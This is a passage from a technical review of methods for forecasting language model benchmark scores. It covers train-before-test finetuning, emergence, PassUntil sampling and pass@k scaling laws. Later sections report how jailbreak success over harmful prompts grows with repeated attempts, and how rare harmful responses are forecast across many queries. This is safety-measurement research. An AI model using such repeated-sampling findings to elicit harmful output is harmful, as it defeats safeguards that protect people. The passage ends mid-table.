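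The evidence for equality is stronger on MMLU than on GSM8K. In a more flexible regression, the remaining difference was −0.4 points (standard error 0.9) on MMLU and 0.0 points (standard error 3.2) on GSM8K. The GSM8K result is compatible with a real difference of up to about 6 points in either direction.

Several checks support the explanation that practice made the difference. Evaluators usually score ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, with cloze evaluation, which measures how probable the model finds each option as a continuation of the question, without listing the options together. Newer models had almost no lead under this method. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Under cloze evaluation, their lead on MMLU fell from about 7 points to less than 1. If the newer models had memorised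 MMLU's answers, changing the format of other benchmarks should not have produced the same gap. The newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice without knowing much more.

In another check, the researchers deliberately trained some of the older models for the tasks, which put them 9 and 22 points ahead of untouched copies. Finetuning both groups then reduced the leads to 0.6 points. However, this was an easy case because the deliberate training and the correction used the same datasets. If a developer had trained a model on different material, finetuning might not remove its lead so completely.

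The newer models' advantage in maths may still have been real, because the 600,000 maths examples, like the GSM8K data in the emergence-law experiments, could have taught the older models a method as well as a format. Equal scores after finetuning show only that the older models could catch up with little extra training.

### What happened to emergence

Finetuning also changed where scores began to rise. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took only the older models, measured their MMLU accuracy at several stages of finetuning, and refitted the curve each time.

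| Task examples seen | Compute at which MMLU scores start to rise | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3·10^22 | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6·10^21 | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1·10^21 | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6·10^20 | 0.95 |

The starting point fell by a factor of 23, from roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy explained by a straight-line fit against the logarithm of compute. The two columns largely measure the same change, because a straight line fits better when fewer models are on the flat part of the curve. Results on GSM8K were similar.

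Emergence laws describe the same shift, but here it appears across many developers' models, with compute in place of loss. The first version of the paper, from July 2024, claimed that emergence would "largely vanish" after the correction. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later wrote that it disappears gradually, which fits the table better because the corner moves to smaller models, and with enough finetuning few models are left below it.

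For multiple-choice tests, cloze evaluation uses less compute than finetuning every model, and it gave smoother and more predictable scaling without any finetuning. Switching to a smoother metric, the Brier score, again did not remove the jump on MMLU.

### Do finetuned rankings carry over to other benchmarks?

If differences in practice explain much of the disagreement between benchmarks' model rankings, giving every model the same practice should make those rankings more alike. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 24 benchmarks with 61 models from six families, none larger than about 14 billion parameters. They finetuned each model separately for each benchmark with LoRA, on up to 50,000 examples, and kept the best of three learning rates, which gave them 1,464 finetuned models.

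Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Finetuning every model on the same data raised the average tau over all pairs of benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ordered 24% of model pairs differently before finetuning and 12% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The biggest outlier was NQ-Open, a set of open-ended factual questions, whose average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

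Part of this improvement doesn't require finetuning. The baseline prompts had no worked examples, and adding five raised the average score to 0.61, which accounts for more than a third of the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models, mostly small ones, did not improve with finetuning. Dropping these probably makes the method look better. They dropped another because its ranking of the models before finetuning ran opposite to almost all the others, which probably makes ordinary testing look better. All but two of the remaining 24 benchmarks score a model by the probabilities it gives to listed answers, so the result may not extend to long written answers or agent tasks.

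A more serious limitation is that much of the agreement comes from large models beating small ones. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size, agreement was much lower.

| Parameters (billions) | Tau before finetuning | Tau after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
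| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Finetuning on the same data gives limited help to a developer choosing between two models with 7 billion parameters. At a tau of 0.28, two benchmarks still rank about 36% of the pairs in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues expected agreement to drop among models of similar size, because the models differ mainly in pretraining compute, which varies much less when size is held constant. The method also helped little in the Yi family, whose models all had similar compute. Agreement there rose only from 0.25 to 0.30.

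Pythia is the opposite case. Its models were trained on the same data and range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Agreement between benchmarks on how to rank them was low before finetuning (0.25) and high afterwards (0.88). For a series of small models trained with the same recipe, finetuning can therefore reveal a ranking that is not clear from ordinary scores.

Loss on new text ranks base models about as well. Zhang and colleagues measured it on Wikipedia, arXiv and StackExchange documents from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. For base models, the loss before any finetuning had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after finetuning. An evaluator who only wants to rank base models might therefore skip the finetuning. For models that had been through instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests, the figure was only 0.51. (Both figures leave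 out Gemma, because the testing software measured its loss unreliably.)

### The same data may not be equally good practice

Models finetuned on the same examples may not benefit equally. At the standard learning rate, finetuning made Qwen 2, Llama 3 8B and several other models worse, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues lowered the rate for them. To check whether their settings favoured older models, they also gave only the newer ones the best of five learning rates on MMLU. The two groups still differed by no more than half a point.

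The choice of examples can matter more than the finetuning settings. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) finetuned a small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. A finetuned score therefore depends on both the model and the data, and a ranking of models could change with the data.

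Wang and Heckel replace the finetuning set with RL on the benchmark's own questions. The model first trains on one question with a known answer, then on the rest, where it is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own sampled answers. Using a different first question changed the MATH500 score by less than a point. They applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to reasoning models that other groups built from it. In the published results, the reasoning models led the base model by 27 points on average, but the lead almost disappeared after the RL step. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's outputs, was an exception and kept its lead.

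### Models as released and models after finetuning

An obvious objection is that most people use a model as its developer released it, so a high score after finetuning doesn't help them if the released model answers badly. Skill with a common format also helps users, and train-before-test deliberately removes that advantage from the comparison.

Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing is the right way to judge whether a model is ready for use. They intend train-before-test for other decisions, such as which checkpoint to continue training or which base model to adapt. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add that people rarely use base models without adapting them. LM-Harmony, a leaderboard that uses the method, is likewise meant for people who plan to finetune a model on their own data. This justification is good for base models but weaker for finished chat models, which many people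 use unchanged and which some companies do not easily let customers finetune.

### From existing models to future ones

The agreement between finetuned rankings is evidence that a model's finetuned score on one benchmark helps predict its rank on others, at least when the models differ substantially in compute. The comparison included only existing models, so it didn't test whether finetuned scores forecast the performance of a later generation.

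The closest thing to such evidence is a smaller analysis by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only compute and benchmark accuracy. It was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K, where chance is 50%. When they finetuned the older models on 64,000 examples and left the newer ones alone, the classifier's accuracy fell to 52% and 53%. The finetuned older models looked much like the next generation without finetuning, as a surrogate should.

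But nobody made a forecast in advance, and the classifier was imprecise, reaching only 65% on MMLU even with a 7-point gap to detect. The match also depended on how much test-like material developers happened to add after 2023. None of the newer models used more compute than the largest older one, Llama 2 70B, so the comparison involved no extrapolation to greater scale. A proper test would be to finetune today's models, publish a predicted score for a model with considerably more compute, and check the prediction once that model exists.

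## Sampling small models up to 100,000 times per problem

For its forecast of GPT-4's pass rates on HumanEval, OpenAI used repeated sampling instead of finetuning. It fitted a power law to the pass rates of much smaller models:

$$-\operatorname{mean}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right] = a\,C^{-b}$$

Here C is training compute, a and b are positive constants, and the mean is over a group of problems. As pass rates approach 100%, the left side falls to zero.

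OpenAI predicted the mean logarithm of the pass rate for each group of problems. It did not forecast GPT-4's ordinary HumanEval score, which turned out to be 67%. The hardest problems in a group dominate the mean logarithm. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, its average score is 45%, but the mean of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of only 3%. OpenAI left out problems that some of the small models never solved, partly because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

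Outsiders cannot repeat the exercise because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, its compute and most of the method. OpenAI published the curve for only the third easiest of its six difficulty bands and described the other results in words. It also gave the Hindsight Neglect task as an example of a capability that is hard to predict. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. OpenAI's earlier models got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a curve fitted to the smaller models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse.

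### How PassUntil measures very low pass rates

Hu and colleagues made an open attempt at the same kind of forecast with a method called PassUntil. The model keeps answering a problem until r answers have passed, and if that takes K samples, the estimated pass rate is r/K. Harder problems therefore get more samples. A problem with a pass rate of one half takes about two samples per success, while one with a pass rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 10,000. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after 100,000 samples per problem, or 10,000 for HumanEval.

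Calculating the probability of one reference solution directly from the model, instead of sampling, can greatly underestimate how often the model would answer correctly. A problem can have many correct answers, and a model can produce the same text from several different sequences of tokens.

The paper proves that r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the pass rate. It does not discuss bias, which is severe for hard problems when r = 1. Suppose the true pass rate p is 0.001. Once in a thousand runs the first sample passes, and the estimate is 1. About as often the second sample is the first to pass, and the estimate is 1/2. These rare early successes pull up the average, which is

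$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\right] = \frac{p\,\ln(1/p)}{1-p}$$

For p = 0.001 this gives 0.0069, almost seven times the true rate. At p = 0.01 the estimate averages 4.7 times the true rate, so a real tenfold improvement from one model to the next would look like a 6.7-fold one. Averaging over many problems doesn't help, because the error is in the same direction on all of them.

With r = 2, the estimate r/K is still about twice the true rate on average. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes the bias for any r of at least 2. For r = 2, the probability of needing exactly K samples is (K − 1)p²(1 − p)^(K−2). Multiplying by 1/(K − 1) and summing over K gives p² · (1/p) = p. The corrected estimate is still very noisy for a single problem. At a true rate of 0.001, its standard deviation is 2.4 times the rate itself, so reducing the noise requires a larger r or averaging over many problems.

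It is unclear how much the bias affected the published forecasts. Part of the bias would cancel if Hu and colleagues measured the target model the same way as the small ones. The bias may not have arisen at all on HumanEval. The pass rates they list for two of the problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests that they drew a fixed batch of 1,600 samples, and the share of successes in a fixed batch is an unbiased estimate of the pass rate.

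### From the loss to a law for pass rates

Hu and colleagues fitted these pass rates with a law that starts from the scaling law for loss. They assume that a model with N parameters has a loss of c_i N^(−α_i) + L_0i on token i of the correct answer, where L_0i is the part that scaling cannot remove. The model's probability for that token is e^(−loss), and its probability for the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities.

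Three assumptions simplify this. One correct answer accounts for most of the probability of success. A strong enough model could solve the problem with certainty, so every L_0i is zero. And all the tokens improve at the same rate α. Writing c for the sum of the c_i, the pass rate PU is then

$$PU = \exp(-c\,N^{-\alpha}), \qquad \log(-\log PU) = \log c - \alpha \log N$$

A plot of log(−log PU) against log N is a straight line with slope −α. OpenAI's power law has the same form, with compute in place of the parameter count N.

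For illustration, if α is about 0.3, each tenfold increase in parameters halves −log PU, which is the same as taking the square root of the pass rate. If the smallest model passes 0.01% of the time, the next three, each ten times larger than the last, pass 1%, 10% and 32% of the time. On a test of 50 problems with one attempt each, the four models' expected scores are 0.005, 0.5, 5 and 16. The ability would seem to appear suddenly, even though one formula describes all four models.

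### The four forecasts

Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, with 36 million to 2.45 billion parameters. They trained one series on code and the other on a mixture of code and other text, using about 20 tokens per parameter for each model. They fitted the law to the six smaller models and predicted the pass rate of the largest, which they call the 2.4B model. Besides HumanEval, they used two tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. In Date Understanding, the model must work out a date from a short description, and in Emoji Movie, it must name the film that a string of emoji depicts.

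They made each forecast in two ways. The dataset-level fit averages the pass rates over all problems and fits one line to the averages. The instance-level fit uses a separate line for each problem and averages the predictions, because pass rates rise much faster on some problems than on others. On one easy HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the 1.5B model. On a hard one, the three smallest models never succeeded and the 1.5B model reached 0.8%. An average over both mostly reflects the easy problem, and it becomes misleading once the pass rate on that problem is close to 100%.

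| Task and model series | Actual pass rate of the 2.4B model | Dataset-level forecast | Error | Instance-level forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code models | 5.990% | 6.550% | +9% | 5.987% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixed models | 4.279% | 5.191% | +21% | 4.402% | +3% |
| Date Understanding, mixed models | 0.346% | 0.377% | +9% | 0.352% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed models | 0.261% | 0.238% | −9% | 0.311% | +19% |

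The paper's abstract gives only the 0.05% error, the lowest of the eight. The instance-level fit was better on three of the four tests, but on Emoji Movie its error was twice the simpler method's. The 0.05% error is also probably smaller than the measurement noise. With 1,600 samples per problem, the 2.4B model's measured score would have a standard error of up to about 0.8% of its value, so agreement this close is partly luck.

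The instance-level forecasts also rely on more than sampling. For hard problems with too few successes to fit a line, Hu and colleagues extrapolated the models' loss on the reference answer and converted it into a pass rate, using a relation fitted on easier problems. They describe this as a way to save compute and point out that the dataset-level fit works without it, though with errors of 9% to 21%.

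A bigger limitation is that the extrapolation was short. The 2.4B model used only about 2.5 times the compute of the 1.5B model, while the six models in the fit covered about a 1,800-fold range of compute. OpenAI's forecast extrapolated to a thousand times the compute of the models it was fitted to. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested the method on models of 10 billion parameters or more.

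Sampling on this scale also picks up accidental successes. From an initial 50 Emoji Movie questions, Hu and colleagues removed nine whose film titles are common words, such as "It", because a model that writes enough random text will eventually include them. Small and large models had similar pass rates on these. They also removed three date questions whose answers a model could copy from the prompt. They picked these by reading the questions, so the choice didn't depend on the 2.4B model's results. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that with a very large number of attempts, flawed reasoning is more likely to reach a correct answer by chance, and recommends between 2 and 32. PassUntil can't stay within that range because it depends on rare successes. An evaluator who uses it should read a sample of the passing answers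 to check that they are real solutions.

### Forecasting further ahead

A later experiment tested longer extrapolations on models that already existed. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems each from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems. They fitted pass@k to the cheaper checkpoints and predicted the most expensive one, repeating this with larger and larger gaps. The curve was

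$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) = E_0 + C_0\,C^{-\alpha}$$

with separate constants for each k. On GSM8K, forecasts from compute were reliable only when the best model in the fit was within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. For pass@10,000 the factor was about 30. Even inside that range, the typical error for k of 1 or 100 was around 10% of −log(pass@k). For a pass rate of 1%, that means a forecast anywhere between about 0.6% and 1.6%.

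The PassUntil law holds only if the extra term E_0 is zero. With few attempts per problem, the fitted E_0 on GSM8K was about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above e^(−2), or 14%. Later models from other developers score above 90%, so this is not a real limit of the task. It may reflect Pythia's training data, or the curve may simply not hold outside the range it was fitted to. At around 100 attempts, E_0 fell to zero on GSM8K, leaving a pure power law, but on MATH it was still 0.45 at 10,000 attempts. PassUntil's straight line therefore describes some tasks and sampling budgets better than others, and this evidence comes from a single model family.

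The same experiment also predicted pass@k from the probability each model gave to the benchmark's written solutions. The constants in this law settled much earlier on GSM8K than those in the law based on compute, even with models that used 100,000 times less compute than the target, but its forecasts were about as accurate.

### Accelerated emergence

On some tasks, pass rates rose faster than the law predicts. Hu and colleagues tested their models on eight BIG-Bench tasks called Unnatural In-Context Learning, in which the model must infer an odd pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of the eight, log(−log PU) curved downwards against log N instead of following a straight line, so each increase in size helped more than the last. They call this accelerated emergence. On most of the others, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts,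 which left too few points to classify the curve.

If the curve steepens as models get larger, a line fitted to small models would underestimate a large one, which is the dangerous direction for a forecast to be wrong. Measuring the small models' pass rates more precisely doesn't fix this, because even accurate rates can fail to show where the curve will steepen.

One proposed cause of emergence is that a task has several steps which must all go right. Hu and colleagues prove that this would bend the curve toward slower improvement. If each step follows the law with its own constants, then −log PU for the whole task is a sum of terms c_i N^(−α_i), and the logarithm of such a sum is a convex function of log N. The steps that improve fastest drive the early progress. Later they are nearly always right, and the step that improves most slowly limits performance. If all steps improve at the same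 rate, the line stays straight. Multi-step reasoning can still make accuracy appear to jump on an ordinary plot, but it can't explain acceleration beyond the law.

Their alternative is that a model contains more than one internal mechanism, or circuit, that can solve the task. If each circuit follows the law and the best one determines the result, the curve bends as they observed. In an invented example with a 100-million-parameter model, circuit A succeeds 0.25% of the time and has an α of 0.1, while circuit B succeeds only 0.0006% of the time but has an α of 0.5.

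| Parameters | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| 1 billion | 0.85% | 2.2% |
| 10 billion | 2.3% | 30% |

B overtakes A at about 570 million parameters. An evaluator with only smaller models would measure A, find that a straight line fits well, and forecast 2.3% for the 10-billion-parameter model, which would actually score about 30%.

The evidence for this hypothesis is weak. Hu and colleagues fitted a weighted mixture of two circuits to the curves, and it matched better than a straight line. But the mixture has four adjustable constants where the line has two, and there were at most seven models to fit, so it would probably have matched better even if the hypothesis were false. Each task had only 20 questions. Nobody looked inside the models for the circuits, and Hu and colleagues call their own validation "superficial". They also fitted the mixture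 to these tasks after the fact and did not use it to forecast any of them.

### The dispute over metrics

Some researchers doubt that emergence is a property of the models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the sudden jumps in ability come mainly from how researchers score answers, for example by requiring every token to be right, and partly from tests with too few questions.

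"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When the answers were four or five digits long, accuracy seemed to jump as the models got larger. The same outputs improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that would have to change to make the answer right. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

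They also found that more than 92% of the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench involved just two of its 39 metrics: exact string match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks when the correct option has the highest probability. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers use those two metrics in general. Comparing metrics on the same models and tasks gives better evidence. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps under the multiple-choice grade but not under the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities.

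Hu and colleagues accept the point about too few measurements and try to address it with PassUntil. They reject the point about metrics, because a smooth score doesn't explain why the score people care about rises suddenly. Snell and colleagues similarly object that many measures of practical or policy interest are inherently discontinuous. This objection seems right for forecasting, since a company that wants to know when a model will write working programs gains little from a smooth edit distance unless it can convert that distance into a pass rate. PassUntil avoids the conversion by measuring the pass rate directly.

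Changing the metric also doesn't always remove the jump. Snell and colleagues still found one on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they used log-probabilities. Du and colleagues saw one on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, whether they used accuracy, the probability of the correct option or the Brier score. Berti and colleagues list other discontinuities that remain under a smoother metric, including one in which training runs that differ only in their random seed end up in two separate groups. The metric explanation is convincing for arithmetic, but it doesn't cover every case. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

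### Why guessing defeats repeated sampling

In their 2024 study of multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct one of four options. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If one wrong option has all 0.6, the model answers incorrectly, even though the probability of the correct answer is still 0.4.

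These shifts among wrong options do not cancel out over a large test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them is close to beating the correct answer. The Brier score did not restore predictability either, since it also depends on the wrong options. Forecasting the probability of every option might work, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. However, for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

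The log-probability of the correct answer tracked compute closely in that study, whereas Snell and colleagues found a jump in a log-probability score. These results are compatible because a high correlation with compute means only that a quantity mostly rises as compute does, and it can rise very slowly at first and then steeply.

Repeated sampling is least useful on multiple-choice questions. On a free-response problem with a pass rate of 0.001, 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of at least one success, and guessing would almost never produce one. But if a model knows the answer to a four-option question 0.1% of the time and otherwise guesses at random, it is right 25.075% of the time. Distinguishing this from 25%, with a gap of two standard errors, takes about 1.3 million samples.

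More samples would not solve the underlying problem. When the answer is a single letter, an evaluator with access to the model's output probabilities can read off the exact pass rate without sampling. But a small model may give the letter C a higher probability whatever the question is. Its pass rate is then above 25% on questions where C is correct and below 25% on the rest, and these differences can easily be larger than the effect of the little it has learned.

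The PassUntil law doesn't fit multiple-choice tests either, because it predicts that pass rates fall towards zero in very small models, whereas on four-option questions they stay near 25%. The stopping rule also inflates the estimates, so that with r = 1, a model that guesses at random gets an average estimate of 46%. Hu and colleagues restrict their method to tasks where guessing scores zero and leave other tasks to future research.

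Others who measure pass@k have dealt with guessing by dropping multiple-choice questions. *ProxyThinker* (2025) reduced MathVision, a set of maths problems with images, to 114 problems without answer options, and *INFUSER* (2026) left out purely multiple-choice benchmarks. An evaluator can also keep the questions but remove the options, although this changes the task and requires a way to grade free-form answers.

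## Predicting many attempts from a few

PassUntil sampled small models heavily to forecast the performance of a larger one. An evaluator can also use a limited number of samples from one model to forecast how that same model will perform over far more attempts. This matters because users of a popular model send it a very large number of requests, and someone trying to get past its safeguards can retry as often as they like.

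Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made the first broad measurement of how much repeated attempts help. They tested models on maths problems, formal proofs and programming, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem (250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues).

| Model | Task | Solved with one attempt | Solved with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
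| Gemma 2B | CodeContests (competition programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia 160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| All eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

The Pythia result on MATH probably includes many lucky guesses, because the grading checks only the final answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 passing solutions that Llama 3 8B, a much stronger model, wrote for problems from GSM8K, an easier benchmark. They found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, but that is weak evidence about a model with 160 million parameters.

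These figures are pass@k, so they assume a perfect verifier. Llama 3 8B's pass@k on MATH rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When a reward model or a majority vote picked the answer, the largest improvement was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Brown and colleagues found that a simple curve often describes the growth:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx \exp(a\,k^{b})$$

Here a and b are negative constants, so −log(pass@k) falls as a power of k. The form comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, with the number of attempts in place of training compute. It fit the formal proofs poorly. The curve was also fitted to the range already measured, so the results show that it can describe pass@k but not that it can forecast it.

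### Where the power law comes from

A power law is surprising here because failure on a single problem falls exponentially: with pass rate p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, that is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) checked this on 128 MATH problems and 159 harmful prompts used for jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse). The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, but for most models the average over problems followed a power law.

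The explanation is that problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

The average failure rate is 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. If every problem had a pass rate of 0.5 instead, the average pass rate would be the same, but the failure rate would be 0.2% after 9 attempts and about 10^−30 after 99.

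For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk), which is near 1 when p is well below 1/k and near 0 when p is well above it. So the problems still unsolved after k attempts are roughly those with pass rates below 1/k. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 1/k of all problems are that hard.

The beta distribution extends this to other mixtures. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), and the even spread is the case α = β = 1. A smaller α puts more problems near zero. *When More Sampling Hurts (2026)* gives the average failure rate, where B is the beta function and Γ the gamma function:

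$$\frac{B(\alpha,\ \beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\ \beta)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}\quad\text{for large } k$$

With α = 1, ten times as many attempts reduce failure tenfold. The same reduction takes a hundred times as many attempts with α = 0.5, and 100,000 times as many with α = 0.2.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of pass rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1), then −log(pass@k) falls as k^(−b). They also prove the converse under mild conditions. The exponent b depends only on the hardest problems, whose pass rates are near zero. When failure is rare, −log(pass@k) is almost equal to the failure rate.

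A real benchmark has a finite number of problems, so its average failure rate is a sum of finitely many exponentials and can follow a power law only over a limited range of the number of attempts, k. Beyond that range, the failure rate either levels off, because some problems are impossible for the model, or falls exponentially once only the hardest solvable problem is left. One of the jailbroken models, Llama 3 8B, shows the second pattern. Every harmful prompt worked on it within the sampling budget, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law.

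### Fitting the distribution of pass rates

The simplest way to extrapolate is to plot pass@k against k on logarithmic axes, draw a straight line through the measured points and extend it. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this often predicts pass rates above 1. A straight line on those axes means pass@k is a constant times a power of k, which has no upper limit. If pass@1 is 1% and pass@10 is 8%, the line gives 64% at 100 attempts and 512% at 1,000. Kazdan and colleagues attribute this regression to Brown and colleagues, but the curve exp(ak^b) stays below 1 when a is negative.

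Both curves have other faults. Estimates of pass@1, pass@2 and so on come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some are much noisier than others. This violates ordinary regression's assumption of independent errors with equal variance. The power law may also appear only at large k. Suppose the true failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.02/k^0.1. The second term is only 2% of the total at k = 1, and a straight log-log line through the failure rates at 1 and 10 attempts mostly reflects the first term. At 10,000 attempts, the second term makes up nearly all of the failure rate, and the line underestimates that rate by a factor of about 50.

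Schaeffer and colleagues had already proposed estimating the distribution of pass rates and calculating pass@k from it. They sorted problems into bins by observed pass rate and fitted a scaled beta-type distribution to the number of problems in each bin. They put problems with no successes in the lowest bin, since the true pass rate of each might be any value too small to detect. On simulated data, their method's error in the exponent was about a tenth of the regression's. According to Kazdan and colleagues, however, the bins put too much weight on very low pass rates, so the method underestimates pass@k when k is large.

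They use a beta-binomial fit instead. It assumes that pass rates follow a beta distribution and chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. The probability of s successes in b attempts at a problem is

$$\Pr(s) = \binom{b}{s}\,\frac{B(s+\alpha,\ b-s+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\ \beta)}$$

The forecast of pass@k is 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β), which always lies between 0 and 1. If all 20 attempts at a problem fail, the method treats this as evidence for any pass rate low enough to make 20 failures likely, instead of setting the rate to zero. The number of attempts can vary by problem, so the evaluator can make more attempts on hard problems.

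Kazdan and colleagues give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts, so easy problems soon stop receiving attempts. They also derive the best allocation for a simpler estimator, assuming the pass rates are already known. To forecast pass@k, the number of attempts at a problem with pass rate p should be proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1), which peaks at p = 1/(2k). For pass@1,000, problems with a pass rate of about 0.05% should therefore get the most attempts, and a problem with a pass rate of 10% should get almost none.

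They tested the combined method on programming problems, MATH, and AdvBench (a set of harmful requests). Existing data with 10,000 attempts per problem served as the ground truth. Given 10,000 attempts in total, or roughly 50 to 100 per problem, the combined method made the most accurate forecasts. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

A simulation separates the effect of the fit from that of the allocation. It used 64 problems with pass rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, averaged four attempts per problem, and predicted pass@1,000. The table gives typical errors in percentage points, converted from the mean squared errors.

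| Method | Attempts spread evenly | Attempts focused on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Binned fit | 17 | 5 |
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The choice of fit made most of the difference. But the even spread is a beta distribution, so the beta-binomial assumption was exactly right here. The expected pass@1,000 was also 99.9%, so always guessing 100% would have done about as well. The simulation is therefore only weak evidence for the replacement fit, though it is good evidence against the binned one.

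The beta-binomial seems reliable for short extrapolations. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy? (2026)* used it on 16 models' coding results to predict a coverage measure over five runs, with an average error of 2.3 percentage points from two runs and 1.5 from three. Forecasts for thousands of attempts are less certain. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that developers of frontier models need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts than the study tested, and that its ground truth cannot resolve pass rates below 1 in 10,000. They add that even with unlimited samples, their forecast may not converge to the true pass@k, because the real pass rates may not follow a beta distribution.

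### Rare behaviour across many queries

The safety concern is often that a model will do something harmful in response to one of a huge number of different queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore extrapolate over queries instead of attempts. Each query has an elicitation probability, the probability that one sampled response shows the harmful behaviour. They measure this probability on a few hundred or a thousand test queries and forecast the highest one among tens of thousands of queries.

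The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For each test query with elicitation probability p, the evaluator calculates the score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. For many distributions, the largest values in big samples approximately follow a Gumbel distribution. If these scores do, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is close to a straight line for large ψ:

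$$\log \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) = a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting the left side to log(1/n) then gives the score that one query in n should exceed, Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a. When this score is converted back to a probability p, −log p falls as a power law in the number of queries, the same form as the pass@k curve.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. A tenfold increase in queries halves −log p, so the forecast is 10^−2 for one query in 10,000 and 10^−1 for one in 100,000. A test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly not show the behaviour, but in a set of 100,000, one query should produce it about a tenth of the time.

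Their main experiments concerned requests for harmful information. For two Claude models and their base models, they used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They compared their method with a log-normal fit, which models all the scores with a normal distribution instead of concentrating on the top ten.

| | Gumbel-tail fit | Log-normal fit |
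|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
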